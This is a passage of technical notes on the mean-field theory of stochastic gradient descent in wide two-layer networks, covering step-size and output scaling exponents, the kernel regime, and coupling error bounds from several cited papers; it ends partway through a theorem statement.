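| Small sampling noise | fourth moments of inputs and labels | bounded gradient of $\sigma_*$, moments of the labels |
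| Uniqueness | bounded $\sigma''$, exponential moment of $c_0$ | bounded second derivatives of $\sigma_*$ |
| Conclusion | weak convergence of distributions on $[0,T]$ | convergence in $\mathcal W_\gamma$ on the half-line $t\ge0$ |

The proof uses the fourth moments of the data because the variance of the sampling noise includes the mean of $|y|^2\|x\|^2$, which is finite if $\mathbb E|y|^4$ and $\mathbb E\|x\|^4$ are finite.

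Convergence in $\mathcal W_\gamma$ allows test functions that grow like $\|w\|^\gamma$, so it applies to quantities such as the mean squared length of the neurons' parameter vectors. Convergence on the half-line means convergence on every bounded interval, so it adds little to a result on a fixed bounded interval.

Requiring bounded derivatives can also mean requiring bounded inputs. For a neuron $\tanh(w\cdot x)$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $x$ times a number between 0 and 1, so it is bounded only if the inputs are. This holds for pixel values but not for Gaussian inputs. Descours and colleagues remark that their theorem would cover their simulated task if two kinks in the activation were smoothed, but the task has Gaussian inputs, so the gradient would remain unbounded. The natural fix is to replace the uniform bound with one based on moments of $\|x\|$, as Sirignano and Spiliopoulos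 do.

The moment argument can fail for the rectified linear unit $\max(0,u)$ because it is unbounded. Suppose the output weights and input weights all have size about $r$. The network's output can then be of order $r^2$ and the gradient of a neuron of order $r$, so the weights may grow at a rate of order $r^3$. The equation $r'=r^3$ with $r(0)=1$ has the solution $1/\sqrt{1-2t}$, which becomes infinite at $t=\frac12$, so the argument cannot rule out that the weights blow up. They need not blow up in actual training, because exact gradient descent in continuous time never increases the loss and so keeps the errors bounded, but a single SGD step may increase the loss. If the output weights are fixed, the growth rate is only linear in $r$ and Grönwall's inequality works again, so unboundedness is a problem mainly when the output weights are trained.

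The kink causes a separate problem, because when two neurons lie on opposite sides of the plane $w\cdot x=0$, the example $x$ moves one and not the other, however close together they are. Averaging over a smooth distribution of inputs fixes this for most positions, since few inputs activate only one of two nearby neurons. But close to $w=0$, a tiny move can reverse the direction of $w$ and change which inputs activate the neuron, so the velocity field has no finite constant $\ell$ there.

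### No rate, and constants that grow with time

The proof shows that the residual of $\mu^N$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$, but it gives no rate for the distance from $\mu^N$ to $\bar\mu$. Prokhorov's theorem guarantees that convergent subsequences exist but doesn't bound how fast they converge, and the rest of the argument doesn't supply a rate either. The method therefore can't be used to calculate how wide a network must be for its predictions to lie within 0.01 of the limit with probability 95%. *On a toy model of interacting neurons* (2014) applies the method to a model of biological neurons and titles its proof "Propagation of chaos without rate". Coupling proofs, which a later section covers, do give rates.

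In return, the method needs only weak assumptions. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos emphasise that they do not assume the network's gradient is bounded or globally Lipschitz, whereas Mei and colleagues assumed both in 2018 and obtained explicit error bounds.

The time horizon $T$ has to stay fixed while $N$ grows. The bound on the output weights contains the factor $e^{\alpha S^2T}$, which would become $N^{\alpha S^2}$ if $T$ grew as $\log N$. The proof would then fail at its first step, which needs a common bound on the weights for all widths.

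## How must step size, sample count and output scale change with width?

So far the effective step size has been $\varepsilon=\alpha/N$, which sets the number of training steps at about $N$ per unit of training time. The same limit appears at many other rates. Let

$$\varepsilon=\alpha N^{-\kappa},\qquad t=\frac k{N^\kappa},$$

with a step exponent $\kappa\ge0$. Reaching training time $t$ now takes about $tN^\kappa$ steps, each with a fresh sample. The learning rate in the textbook sense is $N\varepsilon=\alpha N^{1-\kappa}$, which is the same at every width for $\kappa=1$ and grows with the width for $\kappa<1$.

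The errors can be estimated as before. Each step moves a neuron by order $N^{-\kappa}$, so the Taylor remainder is of order $N^{-2\kappa}$ per step and $N^{-\kappa}$ after $tN^\kappa$ steps. The variance of the sampling martingale also grows by order $N^{-2\kappa}$ per step, reaching order $N^{-\kappa}$ in total. Both vanish as $N\to\infty$ for every $\kappa>0$, while the drift adds up to the same integral as before. The limit equation is therefore the same for all positive $\kappa$, and the exponent affects only the size of the deviations from it.

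### Two errors with different rates

The linear example, in which each neuron computes $wx$ from its single weight $w$, shows the deviations exactly. For a general $\varepsilon$, the variance of its mean weight is

$$\operatorname{Var}(m_k)=\frac vN(1-\varepsilon)^{2k}+\frac{\varepsilon s^2}{2-\varepsilon}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{2k}\big).$$

With $\varepsilon=\alpha N^{-\kappa}$ and $k=tN^\kappa$, the mean squared distance from the limit $m(t)=1-e^{-\alpha t}$ is approximately

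$$\frac{v\,e^{-2\alpha t}}N+\frac{\alpha s^2}2\cdot\frac{1-e^{-2\alpha t}}{N^\kappa}.$$

The random initialization causes the $1/N$ part and the random samples cause the $N^{-\kappa}$ part. (There is also a small systematic error from taking discrete steps, whose square is of order $N^{-2\kappa}$.) For 10,000 neurons and $\alpha=s=v=t=1$, the numbers are:

| $\kappa$ | Samples used | Squared error from initialization | Squared error from sampling | Typical error |
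|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000,000 | 0.000014 | 0.000000004 | 0.0037 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.000014 | 0.000043 | 0.0075 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 0.000014 | 0.0044 | 0.066 |

For $\kappa>1$ the sampling error is negligible, and SGD nearly follows the path that exact gradient descent would take from the same starting weights. Going from $\kappa=1$ to $\kappa=2$ multiplies the number of samples by 10,000 but only halves the typical error, because the initialization error remains.

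At $\kappa=1$ the two parts of the error shrink at the same rate. For $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the sampling error dominates and falls only like $N^{-\kappa/2}$, but each unit of training time uses fewer samples than there are neurons. At width 250,000, one unit takes 500 samples with $\kappa=\frac12$, compared with 250,000 with $\kappa=1$.

Such savings are limited when neurons have many parameters. For SGD with discrete steps, the 2019 theorem of Mei and colleagues bounds the gap between the actual and the limiting loss by terms of order $1/\sqrt N$ and $\sqrt{D\varepsilon}$, up to logarithmic factors and constants that grow with training time, where $D$ is the number of parameters per neuron. If $D$ is fixed, the gap vanishes for every $\kappa>0$. But with 785 parameters per neuron and $\varepsilon=1/500$, $\sqrt{D\varepsilon}$ is larger than 1, so the bound is uninformative at this width.

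With batches of $B$ samples, the sampling part of the squared error is inversely proportional to $BN^\kappa$, the number of samples per unit of training time. It is therefore the same for 100 steps with batches of 100 as for 10,000 steps with single samples. Larger batches do not reduce the systematic error. With 10 steps of size 0.1, for any batch size, the expected mean weight at $t=1$ is 0.651 instead of 0.632.

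### Two regimes in a continuous-time model

*Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks* (De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues, 2020) studies step sizes that scale with the width $N$ as $N^{1-\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ ranges from 0 to 1.

Instead of SGD itself they analyse a continuous-time model, in which Brownian noise imitates the effect of random samples. They pair each neuron with an ideal neuron that starts at the same point and moves in the deterministic limit field. For constant steps, batch size $B$ and any $\kappa>0$, the expected largest squared distance within a pair up to time $T$ is at most

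$$C_T\Big(\frac{N^{-\kappa}}B+\frac1N\Big).$$

The same two rates appear in the linear example. With single samples, initialization contributes about $(1-e^{-\alpha t})^2v/N$ to the squared distance at time $t$, and sampling contributes the same amount as above.

The theorem also covers steps that decay during training. The effective step at training time $t$ is $\delta(1+t)^{-a}$, for some exponent $a$ between 0 and 1, and the bound holds with $\delta$ in place of $N^{-\kappa}$, up to constants. The initial step size therefore determines the rate in the bound, and the decay only changes how fast the limit moves along its path.

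At $\kappa=0$ they find a different limit. The effective step is now a constant $\alpha$, and on the clock $t=\alpha k$ the ideal neuron for single samples follows

$$dZ_t=-\nabla\Psi(Z_t;\mu_t)\,dt+\sqrt\alpha\,\Sigma(Z_t,\mu_t)^{1/2}\,dB_t,\qquad\mu_t=\text{the distribution of }Z_t.$$

The matrix $\Sigma(w,\mu)$ is the covariance of the random part of the gradient for a neuron at $w$. A neuron's path therefore stays random even when its starting point is known. The paper's version also allows other losses and a penalty on the parameters.

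De Bortoli and colleagues looked for the two regimes on MNIST. They started a million neurons from identical weights and compared one weight across seven runs. The weight ended at the same value in every run with $\kappa=\frac14$, but at different values with $\kappa=0$.

They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 neurons, test accuracy was 55.5%, 56.0% and 56.7% for $\kappa=\frac14$, against 56.5%, 56.5% and 57.7% for $\kappa=0$. Training accuracy was 100% for $\kappa=\frac14$ but only 97.2% to 99% for $\kappa=0$. They took this to suggest that large steps keep the network from overfitting. However, the comparison held training time equal but not the number of steps. At width 50,000, the runs with $\kappa=\frac14$ took about 15 times as many steps on the same 50,000 training images, which gave those networks many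 more chances to memorize the images.

### What remains random when the step size is fixed

The continuous-time model gives each neuron an independent Brownian motion, whereas SGD updates all neurons using the same sample. This difference does not affect the limit for $\kappa>0$, since the noise disappears either way, but it does change the limit at $\kappa=0$.

In the linear example, $\Sigma=s^2$. The model's independent noises average out over the neurons, so the mean weight becomes deterministic as $N$ grows, while the variance of the weights across neurons increases by $\alpha s^2$ per unit of time. But in real SGD, the spread of the weights never increases, and their mean keeps fluctuating with a variance near $0.053\,s^2$ for $\alpha=0.1$ at any width.

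The MNIST experiment cannot distinguish the two kinds of noise, because it compared a weight across runs, and both kinds make the weight vary between runs. Comparing neurons within one run could distinguish them, because neurons that start with identical parameters stay identical under SGD but would diverge under independent noise.

To find the correct limit at $\kappa=0$, fix the sequence of samples in advance. At each step every neuron then moves by the same rule,

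$$w\mapsto w+\alpha\big(y_k-g_k(x_k)\big)\nabla\sigma_*(w,x_k),$$

where $g_k$ is the current prediction. Only the starting points are still random, and a large number of neurons averages them out. The limiting path of distributions is therefore a function of the samples, and a new sequence of samples produces a new path. Two neurons become independent only given the samples. Without that condition they stay correlated at any width, and propagation of chaos fails.

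Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi (2022), in *Conservative SPDEs as fluctuating mean field limits of stochastic gradient descent*, derive a continuous-time version of this random limit, a stochastic partial differential equation (an equation for the density with a noise term). They index the noise by training examples instead of neurons, so the same noise acts on every neuron, with an effect that depends on the neuron's position. In the linear example, their equation shifts $\mu_0$ by a random $m_t$ that satisfies $dm_t=(1-m_t)\,dt+\sqrt\varepsilon\,s\,dB_t$, where $B_t$ is a single Brownian motion for the whole network. The variance of $m_t$ settles at $\varepsilon s^2/2$, or $0.050\,s^2$ for $\varepsilon=0.1$, slightly below SGD's exact variance because SGD takes discrete steps.

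They motivate the fixed step by practice, where networks are very wide and learning rates only moderately small. Their learning rate, however, is the effective step $\varepsilon$. Under mean-field scaling, widening the network without changing the textbook learning rate gives $\kappa=1$, and the noise vanishes. Their equation can still be useful in that case. At $\varepsilon=1/N$, its solutions match the distribution of SGD paths with an error smaller than order $N^{-1/2}$, whereas the deterministic limit has an error of order $N^{-1/2}$.

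Gess and colleagues also bound the squared $\mathcal W_2$ distance between their finite network and the deterministic limit by a constant times $\varepsilon+1/N$. The $\varepsilon$ part agrees with the calculations above, but the $1/N$ part is too small for neurons with many parameters. It relies on the claim that the squared $\mathcal W_2$ distance between $N$ independent starting points and $\mu_0$ is at most of order $1/N$. If $\mu_0$ has a bounded density in $D$ dimensions, most of its mass is at least a distance of order $N^{-1/D}$ from the nearest of the $N$ points, so the squared distance is at least of order $N^{-2/D}$. For $D\ge3$ this is larger than $1/N$, and for $D=784$ and 10,000 neurons, $N^{-1/D}$ is about 0.99. The $1/N$ rate is correct for averages of a fixed smooth test function, such as the mean weight.

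### Noise added on purpose

The Gaussian noise $\omega^i_k/N^\beta$ that Descours and colleagues add to neuron $i$ at each step gives every coordinate a variance of $N^{-2\beta}$. Over $tN^\kappa$ steps this makes

$$tN^\kappa\cdot N^{-2\beta}=tN^{\kappa-2\beta}.$$

If $\beta>\kappa/2$, this variance vanishes in the limit. If $\beta=\kappa/2$, it equals $t$ at every width, so the noise remains in the limit. For smaller $\beta$, it diverges. For example, with 10,000 neurons, $\kappa=1$ and $\beta=\frac14$, the noise alone would give each coordinate a standard deviation of 10 after one unit of time. Descours and colleagues take $\kappa=1$ and prove their law of large numbers for all $\beta$ above the threshold of $\frac12$.

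The added-noise martingale does not cause this threshold. Its variance is of order $N^{-1-2\beta}$ per step and $N^{\kappa-1-2\beta}$ in total, which is only of order $1/N$ at $\beta=\kappa/2$. At $\kappa=1$, the martingale would remain in the limit only for $\beta=0$.

What survives at the threshold is the second-order Taylor term. For $f(w)=w^2$ and one parameter per neuron, adding noise to a neuron gives

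$$(w+N^{-\beta}\omega)^2=w^2+2N^{-\beta}w\,\omega+N^{-2\beta}\omega^2.$$

The middle term largely cancels, but the last term has mean $N^{-2\beta}$ and accumulates. With 10,000 neurons, $\kappa=1$ and $\beta=\frac12$, it adds about 0.0001 to the mean square of the weights at each step, or about 1 over 10,000 steps. If the weights are of order 1, the middle term contributes a random deviation of order 0.02 over the same period.

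For a general test function, the expected second-order change is $\frac12N^{-2\beta}\Delta f(w)$, where the Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ in each coordinate. Summed over the steps at $\beta=\kappa/2$, it adds an integral to the limit equation, whose density form becomes

$$\partial_tp=\alpha\operatorname{div}\big(p\,\nabla\Psi(\cdot\,;p)\big)+\tfrac12\Delta p.$$

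The new term makes the density spread as heat does. Third-order Taylor terms don't matter, because their sum is at most of order $N^{\kappa-3\beta}=N^{-\kappa/2}$.

Each neuron now follows $dZ_t=-\alpha\nabla\Psi(Z_t;\bar\mu_t)\,dt+dB_t$, where $B_t$ is its own Brownian motion. In the limit, the distribution of neurons is deterministic, although each neuron's path is random. Descours and colleagues only remark on the case $\beta=\frac12$ and credit it to Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, who treated it in 2018 at fixed times rather than for the whole path.

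In their noisy version of SGD, Mei and colleagues set the noise at this threshold. Its variance is proportional to the step size, so its typical size is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, or $N^{-\kappa/2}$, and the Laplacian term appears for every $\kappa>0$. The noise can help training get past poor local minima, as in the earlier example with two peaks, where a diffusing neuron can cross the valley.

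### A different output scale

Mean-field scaling divides the summed output by $N$. Yu and Spiliopoulos (2020), in *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions*, divide it by $N^\gamma$ instead,

$$g_W^N(x)=\frac1{N^\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^Nc^i\,\sigma(w^i\cdot x),$$

for output exponents $\gamma$ from $\frac12$ to 1. The value $\gamma=\frac12$ corresponds to Xavier initialization, a common way of choosing starting weights in practice.

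The learning rate has to change along with $\gamma$. If an SGD step has effective step size $\varepsilon$, every neuron moves by a distance of order $\varepsilon$. The prediction at an input $x'$ adds up the effects of $N$ such moves, each with weight $N^{-\gamma}$, and changes by approximately

$$\varepsilon N^{1-\gamma}\,\big(y_k-g_k(x_k)\big)\,K_k(x_k,x'),$$

where $K_k(x,x')$ is again the average over neurons of $\nabla\sigma_*(W^i,x)\cdot\nabla\sigma_*(W^i,x')$. On the clock $t=k/N$, the prediction changes at a finite speed if $\varepsilon N^{1-\gamma}=\alpha/N$, so $\varepsilon=\alpha N^{\gamma-2}$. In the update, $\varepsilon$ equals the learning rate divided by $N^\gamma$. The learning rate must therefore be

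$$\frac\alpha{N^{2-2\gamma}},$$

as in the theorems of Yu and Spiliopoulos. It is constant at $\gamma=1$ and equals $\alpha/N$ at $\gamma=\frac12$. If it shrank faster with width, the prediction would never leave its starting value. If it shrank more slowly, the speed of the prediction would grow without limit as the network widened.

Over $N$ steps each neuron moves by about $N\varepsilon$, which is of order $N^{\gamma-1}$. With 10,000 neurons this is of order 1 for $\gamma=1$, 0.1 for $\gamma=\frac34$ and 0.01 for $\gamma=\frac12$. A shift of 0.01 hardly changes a neuron, but each neuron's weight in the output is 0.01 at $\gamma=\frac12$, compared with 0.0001 at $\gamma=1$. If all 10,000 neurons shift by 0.01 in a helpful direction at $\gamma=\frac12$, the output changes by $10{,}000\times0.01\times0.01=1$.

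### Why the kernel stops changing

For every $\gamma<1$ the movement of each neuron vanishes as $N$ grows. The distribution of neurons then stays at $\mu_0$, and so does any average over it, including $K$. The limiting prediction satisfies

$$\frac d{dt}g_t(x')=\alpha\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[(y-g_t(x))\,K_0(x,x')\big],$$

$$K_0(x,x')=\mathbb E_{\mu_0}\big[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')+c^2\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x')\,x\cdot x'\big].$$

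$K_0$, the neural tangent kernel, is fixed before training and does not depend on the labels. For $\gamma=1$, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018) derived the same equation with $K_0$ replaced by $K_t$, which changes along with the neurons.

With a fixed kernel, one can follow the predictions without the neurons, and their equation is linear. Suppose the data consist of $n$ fixed training examples, and collect the predictions in a vector $g_t$ and the labels in a vector $Y$. Then

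$$g_t-Y=e^{-At}(g_0-Y),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac\alpha nK_0(x_i,x_j).$$

Yu and Spiliopoulos state conditions under which the matrix $A$ is positive definite, so the training error falls to zero exponentially fast. The training inputs must point in distinct directions, and the activation must grow more slowly than any power and not be a polynomial. The hyperbolic tangent is one such activation. No comparably simple argument is available at $\gamma=1$, where the kernel changes during training.

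The output weights initially have mean zero, so the initial prediction is $N^{-\gamma}$ times a sum of $N$ independent mean-zero terms, and its size is of order $N^{1/2-\gamma}$. It vanishes in the limit for $\gamma>\frac12$, but at $\gamma=\frac12$ it converges to a Gaussian random variable with variance $\mathbb E_{\mu_0}[c^2\sigma(w\cdot x)^2]$. The limiting prediction is then random, although the equation that governs it is deterministic. If the output weights did not have mean zero, the initial prediction would grow like $N^{1-\gamma}$ for every $\gamma<1$.

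The linear example makes the trade-off explicit. Its prediction is $q_kx$ with $q_k=N^{1-\gamma}m_k$, and with $\varepsilon=\alpha N^{\gamma-2}$ the update becomes

$$q_{k+1}=q_k+\frac\alpha N\,(1-q_k+\zeta_k).$$

This is the old recursion for the mean weight at $\kappa=1$. Only the initial variance is different, $vN^{1-2\gamma}$ instead of $v/N$, and therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(q_{Nt})\approx v\,e^{-2\alpha t}N^{1-2\gamma}+\frac{\alpha s^2}2\cdot\frac{1-e^{-2\alpha t}}N.$$

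With 10,000 neurons and $\alpha=s=v=t=1$, the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.37 at $\gamma=\frac12$, 0.037 at $\gamma=\frac34$ and 0.0075 at $\gamma=1$. (The kernel of this example is $xx'$ whatever the weights are, so the example cannot show the effect of a changing kernel.)

### Between the two extremes

For $\gamma$ strictly between $\frac12$ and 1, Yu and Spiliopoulos calculate how a finite network's predictions on the training inputs deviate from the fixed-kernel limit. The two main corrections are a random term of order $N^{-(\gamma-1/2)}$ from the random initial prediction and a deterministic term of order $N^{-(1-\gamma)}$ from the movement of the neurons, which slightly changes the kernel. The random term is larger for $\gamma<\frac34$ and the deterministic one for $\gamma>\frac34$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, further deterministic terms of order $N^{-2(1-\gamma)}$, $N^{-3(1-\gamma)}$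 and so on also exceed the random one. They prove the first two orders of this expansion and derive the rest by a formal argument.

The variance of the predictions is thus of order $N^{1-2\gamma}$. It decreases as $\gamma$ rises, and at $\gamma=\frac12$ it does not depend on the width. All of these corrections also decay exponentially in training time, so Yu and Spiliopoulos conclude that there is no trade-off between bias and variance to leading order. This conclusion applies only to the training inputs, where each of these networks ends up fitting the labels. The variance of the predictions on new inputs need not vanish with time.

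They therefore measured test accuracy experimentally, training networks on MNIST with 100, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 hidden neurons and six values of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1, using the learning rate $1/N^{2-2\gamma}$. Test accuracy rose steadily with $\gamma$ at every width, and the gap between small and large $\gamma$ was larger in wider networks. The order was the same with squared loss and with cross-entropy, a classification loss. On CIFAR-10, eight-layer convolutional networks also did better as $\gamma$ approached 1, though the theory does not cover them.

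These results favour mean-field scaling, but they don't establish that it generalizes better, because accuracy on the training images also rose with $\gamma$. Networks with larger $\gamma$ may just have fitted the data more closely in the same number of passes.

The networks in these experiments are also too narrow to be close to the fixed-kernel limit when $\gamma$ is near 1. With 3,000 neurons and $\gamma=0.9$, the factor $N^{\gamma-1}$ is 0.45, so neurons move almost half as far as under mean-field scaling. Reducing the factor to 0.1 would take $10^{10}$ neurons. In the theory, every $\gamma$ below 1 belongs to the fixed-kernel regime, but a network of finite width changes gradually from one behaviour to the other.

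### The kernel regime as the beginning of training

Mei and colleagues reach the fixed kernel from the mean-field limit itself. They multiply the output by a scale factor, here called $\theta$:

$$g(x)=\frac\theta N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_*(W^i,x).$$

In this analysis, the width $N$ goes to infinity first, with exact gradients and continuous time, and the output scale $\theta$ becomes large afterwards. By the chain rule, each neuron's gradient contains an extra factor of $\theta$, so neurons move $\theta$ times as fast as they would with $\theta = 1$. The output multiplies their movement by $\theta$ again, so it changes $\theta^2$ times as fast. In time $1/\theta^2$, the output therefore changes by order 1 while the neurons move only a distance of order $1/\theta$.

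On a clock that measures time in units of $1/\theta^2$, the error of the prediction evolves at normal speed and the kernel barely changes. Let $u_t$ be this error as a function of the input, and let $u^*_t$ be the error one would get with the kernel frozen at $K_0$. If the output weights are fixed, the root-mean-square difference between them satisfies

$$\|u_t-u_t^*\|\le C\,\frac{D^{3/2}\,t^2}\theta,$$

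where $C$ depends on the initial loss and the smoothness of the problem. With trained output weights the bound has another factor, which stays close to 1 while $t$ is small compared with $\theta$.

The right-hand side grows with $t$, so for a given $\theta$ the bound covers only an initial stretch of training. Mei and colleagues describe the kernel regime as the beginning of the dynamics and the mean-field regime, in which the kernel moves, as the behavior on longer time scales. If the error nearly vanishes before the neurons move noticeably, the initial stretch covers all of training. The bound is weak for high-dimensional inputs, since $D^{3/2}$ is about 22,000 for neurons with 785 parameters.

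Setting $\theta=N^{1-\gamma}$ turns the output scale $\theta/N$ into $N^{-\gamma}$ and connects this account with the previous one. The neurons move a distance of order $1/\theta=N^{\gamma-1}$, and the time unit $1/\theta^2=N^{-(2-2\gamma)}$ is the factor by which Yu and Spiliopoulos reduce the learning rate. The two accounts differ only at $\gamma=\frac12$, where $\theta=\sqrt N$. When the output weights have mean zero, the random initial prediction has size $\theta/\sqrt N$. It vanishes if $N$ goes to infinity before $\theta$ does, but remains of order 1 if $\theta$ grows as $\sqrt N$.

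### Exponents and limits

In the rows with $\gamma=1$, training time is $t=k/N^\kappa$. In the rows with $\gamma<1$, it is $t=k/N$.

| Output exponent | Effective step $\varepsilon$ | Added noise $N^{-\beta}$ | Samples up to time $t$ | Behaviour as $N\to\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=1$ | $\alpha N^{-\kappa}$, $\kappa>1$ | none | $tN^\kappa$ | transport equation; initialization error of order $N^{-1/2}$ dominates |
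| $\gamma=1$ | $\alpha/N$ | none | $tN$ | transport equation; both errors of order $N^{-1/2}$ |
| $\gamma=1$ | $\alpha N^{-\kappa}$, $0<\kappa<1$ | none | $tN^\kappa$ | transport equation; sampling error of order $N^{-\kappa/2}$ dominates |
| $\gamma=1$ | $\alpha$ | none | $t$ | random path of distributions, with noise shared by all neurons |
| $\gamma=1$ | $\alpha N^{-\kappa}$, $\kappa>0$ | $\beta>\kappa/2$ | $tN^\kappa$ | same transport equation as without noise |
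| $\gamma=1$ | $\alpha N^{-\kappa}$, $\kappa>0$ | $\beta=\kappa/2$ | $tN^\kappa$ | transport equation with a Laplacian term |
| $\gamma=1$ | $\alpha N^{-\kappa}$, $\kappa>0$ | $\beta<\kappa/2$ | $tN^\kappa$ | variance from the added noise diverges |
| $\frac12<\gamma<1$ | $\alpha N^{\gamma-2}$ | none | $tN$ | neurons stay at $\mu_0$; fixed kernel, deterministic prediction |
| $\gamma=\frac12$ | $\alpha N^{-3/2}$ | none | $tN$ | neurons stay at $\mu_0$; fixed kernel, random Gaussian initial prediction |

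## How accurate is the limit at a finite width and sample count?

The compactness proof gives convergence without a rate, so it leaves open whether 800 neurons are enough for a given purpose. The coupling method gives a rate by pairing each real neuron with an ideal neuron that starts at the same point and moves as it would in an infinitely wide network, then bounding the distance between the two.

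### Real neurons and their ideal partners

Take the clock $t=k\varepsilon$ and the update $W^i_{k+1}=W^i_k+\varepsilon\,(y_k-g_k(x_k))\nabla\sigma_*(W^i_k,x_k)$, where $g_k$ is the current prediction. The ideal neuron $\bar W^i$ follows

$$\frac{d\bar W^i_t}{dt}=-\nabla\Psi(\bar W^i_t;\bar\mu_t),\qquad\bar W^i_0=W^i_0.$$

The field in this equation is deterministic, so an ideal neuron's position depends only on its own starting point. Because the starting points are independent, the ideal neurons stay independent at all times, each with distribution $\bar\mu_t$. If $|f|\le1$, the average of $f$ over these neurons is within about $1/\sqrt N$ of $\langle f,\bar\mu_t\rangle$ by the ordinary law of large numbers.

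Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest distance between any real neuron and its partner up to time $t$. If the slope of $f$ never exceeds 1, the averages of $f$ over real and ideal neurons differ by at most $\Delta(t)$, so it remains to bound $\Delta(t)$.

Partners separate for two reasons. Even if every real neuron sat exactly on its partner, the force on it would differ slightly from the limiting force, because $N$ points are only a sample from $\bar\mu_t$ and each step uses a single example. And once the real neurons have strayed, they feel different forces and also exert different forces on one another. If $\delta$ bounds the accumulated errors of the first kind, then

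$$\Delta(t)\le\delta+K\int_0^t\Delta(s)\,ds,$$

and Grönwall's inequality gives $\Delta(T)\le\delta\,e^{KT}$.

Mei and colleagues made this argument in a single step in 2018, following Sznitman's lectures. In 2019 they split it into four steps, which shows where each error comes from.

### Four links from the equation to SGD

They placed two systems between the ideal neurons and SGD, and started all four from the same $N$ points. The first is the interacting neurons, which move in continuous time under exact gradients like the ideal neurons, but in the field of their own empirical measure. The second is gradient descent, which takes steps of size $\varepsilon$ instead of moving in continuous time. SGD differs from gradient descent only in using the gradient for one example instead of the exact gradient.

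The table gives their bounds on the change in loss at each link, for networks with fixed output weights. The bounds that involve $z$ hold with probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$. The last column gives the typical change in the mean weight in the linear example with one parameter per neuron, for 100 neurons, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $s=v=T=1$.

| Link | New source of error | Bound on the change in loss | Linear example |
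|---|---|---|---|
| Limit → ideal neurons | random starting points | $K\,(\sqrt{\log(NT)}+z)/\sqrt N$ | 0.100 |
| Ideal → interacting neurons | field of $N$ neurons | $Ke^{KT}(\sqrt{\log(NT)}+z)/\sqrt N$ | 0.063 |
| Interacting neurons → gradient descent | discrete steps | $Ke^{KT}\varepsilon$ | 0.002 |
| Gradient descent → SGD | random examples | $Ke^{KT}\sqrt{T\varepsilon}\,(\sqrt{D+\log N}+z)$ | 0.066 |

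The ideal neurons are an independent sample from $\bar\mu_t$. Their expected loss differs from the limiting loss by at most $K/N$, because only $N$ of the $N^2$ interaction terms pair a neuron with itself. Moving a single neuron changes the loss by at most $K/N$, so by McDiarmid's inequality the loss deviates from its mean by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $e^{-N\delta^2/K}$. A union bound over about $T\sqrt N$ times extends this to all times up to $T$, since the loss changes by at most $K/\sqrt N$ between neighbouring times. This step introduces only a logarithm into the error bound.

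For the interacting neurons, write $U(w,w')=\mathbb E_\pi[\sigma_*(w,x)\,\sigma_*(w',x)]$. Its gradient $\nabla_1U$ in the first argument is the force between two neurons, up to sign. If all neurons sat on their ideal positions, the force on neuron $i$ would be off by

$$\frac1N\sum_{j\ne i}\Big[\nabla_1U(\bar W^i,\bar W^j)-\int\nabla_1U(\bar W^i,w)\,\bar\mu_t(dw)\Big],$$

apart from a term of order $1/N$. Given $\bar W^i$, this is an average of independent vectors with mean zero and length at most $2K$. Its mean squared length is at most $4K^2/N$, whatever the number of coordinates. Grönwall's inequality then adds the factor $e^{KT}$.

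Gradient descent is Euler's method applied to the dynamics of the interacting neurons, with the usual error of order $\varepsilon$. The comparison between gradient descent and SGD uses the martingale bound from the discussion of sampling noise, and it is the only comparison whose error bound contains $D$.

In the linear example, the four typical errors add up to 0.231, but the actual standard deviation of the mean weight is 0.075. One reason is that the errors from the first two links partly cancel. If the starting weights happen to average 0.1 instead of 0, the ideal neurons keep this offset permanently, but training removes 63% of it from the interacting neurons by $T=1$. The chain bounds only the size of each change, so its total doesn't account for such cancellations.

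### The bounds of 2018 and 2019

Both papers use the squared loss without the factor $\frac12$. We write it as $R_N(W_k)$ for the network after $k$ steps and $R(\bar\mu_t)$ for the limit. The effective step size is $2\varepsilon\,\xi(k\varepsilon)$.

The theorem that Mei and colleagues proved in 2018 has three assumptions:

- The function $\xi$ is bounded and Lipschitz, and its integral over all times is infinite.
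- The labels and $\sigma_*$ are bounded, and the gradient of $\sigma_*$ with respect to the neuron parameters is sub-Gaussian.
- The gradients of $V(w)=-\mathbb E_\pi[y\,\sigma_*(w,x)]$ and of $U$ are bounded and Lipschitz.

**Theorem 3 (2018).** Let the starting parameters be independent draws from $\mu_0$, let $\varepsilon\le1$, and define

$$\mathrm{err}_{N,D}(z)=\sqrt{\max(1/N,\varepsilon)}\,\Big[\sqrt{D+\log(N/\varepsilon)}+z\Big].$$

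There is a constant $C$, depending only on the constants in the assumptions, such that for any $f$ with $|f|\le1$ and slope at most 1,

$$\sup_{k\le T/\varepsilon}\big|\langle f,\nu^N_k\rangle-\langle f,\bar\mu_{k\varepsilon}\rangle\big|\le Ce^{CT}\mathrm{err}_{N,D}(z),$$

$$\sup_{k\le T/\varepsilon}\big|R_N(W_k)-R(\bar\mu_{k\varepsilon})\big|\le Ce^{CT}\mathrm{err}_{N,D}(z),$$

with probability $1-e^{-z^2}$. Moreover, at any fixed $t$, the empirical measure converges weakly to $\bar\mu_t$ almost surely if $N\to\infty$ and $\varepsilon\to0$ with $N/\log(N/\varepsilon)\to\infty$ and $\varepsilon\log(N/\varepsilon)\to0$.

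The 2019 theorem of Mei and colleagues applies to neurons of the form $c\,\sigma(x;w)$. It makes similar assumptions about $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma_*$, so the output weight $c$ has to be within a fixed bound only at the start of training.

**Theorem 1 (2019).** Let $T\ge1$. There are constants $K$ and $K_0$, depending only on the constants in the assumptions, with the following properties.

(A) If the output weights stay fixed, then with probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$

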